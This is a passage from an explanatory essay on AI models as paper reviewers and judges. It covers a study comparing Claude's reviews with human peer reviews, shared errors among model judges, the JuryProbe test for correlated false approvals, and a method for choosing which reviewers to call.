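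Researchers collected 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper in two setups. In the first, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the second, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews without knowing which was which. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in every pair. Three former journal editors, who looked at ten randomly chosen pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

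The AI judge is the easiest part to criticise. Heng Li points out that models make similar judgements, so GPT-5.5 may have preferred Claude's reviews because it would have made the same points. Kim and colleagues' study of shared errors shows that choosing a judge from another developer doesn't remove this risk. In the 22 October version, the judge also based the overall ranking on the reviews alone, so it could not detect a serious flaw in the paper that both reviews had missed. King and Worthington did test for other explanations, for example by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and by checking each review's claims against the paper.

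The editors' verdicts are harder to dismiss, but they cover only ten pairs, and Li doubts that the editors read the papers closely enough to judge the reviews' scientific depth. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, found the study interesting but argues that it doesn't support its headline claims.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite one in which human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another in which two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria. Carnegie Mellon University had expert scientists judge each comment in the reviews of 78 papers. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of them.

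King and Worthington's findings are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues, because one study compared individual reviews and the other examined what happens when a panel combines several. Suppose a paper has ten weaknesses. Each person finds four of them, independently of the others. Each model finds six, but all the models find the same six. A single AI review then finds more weaknesses than a single human one, but three people together find 7.8 on average, while eight models together still find only six.

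The tasks also differed. RapidPeer's reviewers write comments to help an author revise, and the author can ignore a bad comment. A conference panel has to give scores that separate good papers from weaker ones, so an error that every reviewer shares directly affects the decision. King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers, or what would happen if whole fields relied on them. Times Higher Education reports that they worry AI reviews could push research towards the same arguments and conclusions.

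### Checking agreement against a source

When reviewers make the same errors, a developer can't rely on disagreement to show which verdicts to recheck. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) proposes testing a panel for shared errors in advance and, if it has them, checking the panel's approvals against a source.

Their panel of three small open-weight models judged short factual claims from memory. To test the panel, a developer gives it claims that are known to be false and measures two things. One is the correlation between the reviewers' false approvals. The other is the lift, which shows how much more often the reviewers all approve a false claim than they would if they erred independently:

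$$L = \frac{\text{share of false claims that all reviewers approve}}{p_1\, p_2\, p_3}$$

where *p*ⱼ is the share of false claims that reviewer *j* approves. In claims with an altered number, all three reviewers approved 15.9% of the false ones, compared with about 5.1% for independent reviewers, so the lift was 3.13. In claims with an altered name, the shares were 3.1% and 0.17%, and the lift was about 18. (These shares leave out false claims that GPT-4o also failed to reject, so that very hard claims don't explain the result.)

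The method flags a panel as risky if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and unanimous false approvals are too frequent to be due to chance. It tests for chance by randomly reassigning each reviewer's false approvals to other false claims 3,000 times. If it flags the panel, the same three reviewers recheck every claim the majority approved, this time with a trusted source. Claims the majority rejected stay rejected.

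Zhou and Lin compared this with other choices of which claims to check:

| Claims checked against a source | False approved, numbers | True approved, numbers | False approved, names | True approved, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Those with split votes | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| Those the majority approved | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| All | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

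Checking the approvals removes every unanimous false approval, whereas checking only split votes removes none of them. Compared with checking everything, checking the approvals takes about half as many extra reviewer calls for numbers and 62% fewer for names. But it leaves around 40% of true claims rejected, because the panel often rejects them at the start and those rejections are not checked.

Whether to check only the approved claims depends on the cost of finding a source. With 150 true and 150 false claims about numbers, checking only the approved ones means finding about 149 fewer sources but losing about 63 true claims. It is therefore better than checking everything only if finding a source costs more than about 42% of what an approved true claim is worth. A code reviewer that can run the tests for a few cents should run them on everything.

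False approvals fell to zero under ideal conditions, when the sources directly contradicted the altered claims. When a simple keyword search supplied the sources for scientific claims, false approvals fell from 21.1% to about 2%, but approvals of true claims also fell, from 59.5% to around 30%. More checking can also increase false approvals. On claims that contradicted themselves, the reviewers approved 13.8% of the false ones when they checked everything against a source, compared with 1.3% when they judged from memory. The method flagged the panel in none of ten trials with those claims.

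A panel that passes the test can also become unreliable when the kind of false claim changes. If the false claims changed from self-contradictory ones to ones with altered numbers and nobody repeated the test, the panel would approve 42.9% of them. The method gives no guarantee even on familiar claims, and Zhou and Lin did not find a natural set of claims on which a panel reliably passed. So a flag is good evidence that a panel's agreement needs checking, but the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the agreement needs no checking.

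A panel also needs a new test when its reviewers change. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* describes a five-model panel that ranked rejected conference papers much as the human reviewers had. However, how strictly the panel graded overall depended on which models were on it, so a pass mark set for one panel could be too lenient or too strict for another.

### Calling more reviewers only when they help

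A test can also show how many reviewers to pay for. Zhu and colleagues use a set of labelled outputs to measure what each additional reviewer contributes to the ones already on the panel. Let *R*(*S*) be the average squared error of the best prediction of the right answer from the votes of panel *S*. The value of adding reviewer *j* is then

$$g(j \mid S) = R(S) - R(S \cup \{j\})$$

The program starts with no reviewers and repeatedly adds the one with the largest gain after subtracting its cost. It stops when no remaining reviewer would add more than a set amount, which was 0.005 in most of the experiments. A reviewer that only duplicates information from the rest of the panel is never added, however accurate it is on its own. The program then runs the same search separately for each type of output, so that a safety specialist, for example, judges only the requests where it helps.

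With up to seven reviewers to choose from, most of them small, the accuracy on outputs held back for testing was as follows:

| Task | Best single reviewer | All reviewers | Selected reviewers | Reviewers called, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar: following instructions | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Reasoning in school maths answers | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| JailbreakBench: safety | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 |
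| Code that may fail hidden tests | 97.7% | 96.2% | 99.0% | 1.7 |
| MATH-500: harder maths | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 |
| RewardBench: better of two answers | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.8 |
| Chatbot Arena: users' preferences | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |

The best panel size varied a lot. On the Chatbot Arena answers, the program called one reviewer and stopped. On harder maths, the full panel was slightly more accurate than the selected one. For code, the first choice could be an automatic test that cost a tenth as much as a model's review.

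The method mainly saves money. When Zhu and colleagues instead called every reviewer and trained a program to weight the votes, the squared error was lower than with selected reviewers in nine of ten settings, but the cost was about two to seven times as high. The largest gain in the table, on LLMBar, may be hard to repeat in practice because the method used the dataset's own labels for whether each pair of answers was ordinary or a deliberate trap, and nobody labels traps for a working panel. On JailbreakBench, the method selected reviewers using only the output of another safety classifier, which a developer could obtain in advance, and the gain over the best single reviewer was 1.8 points.
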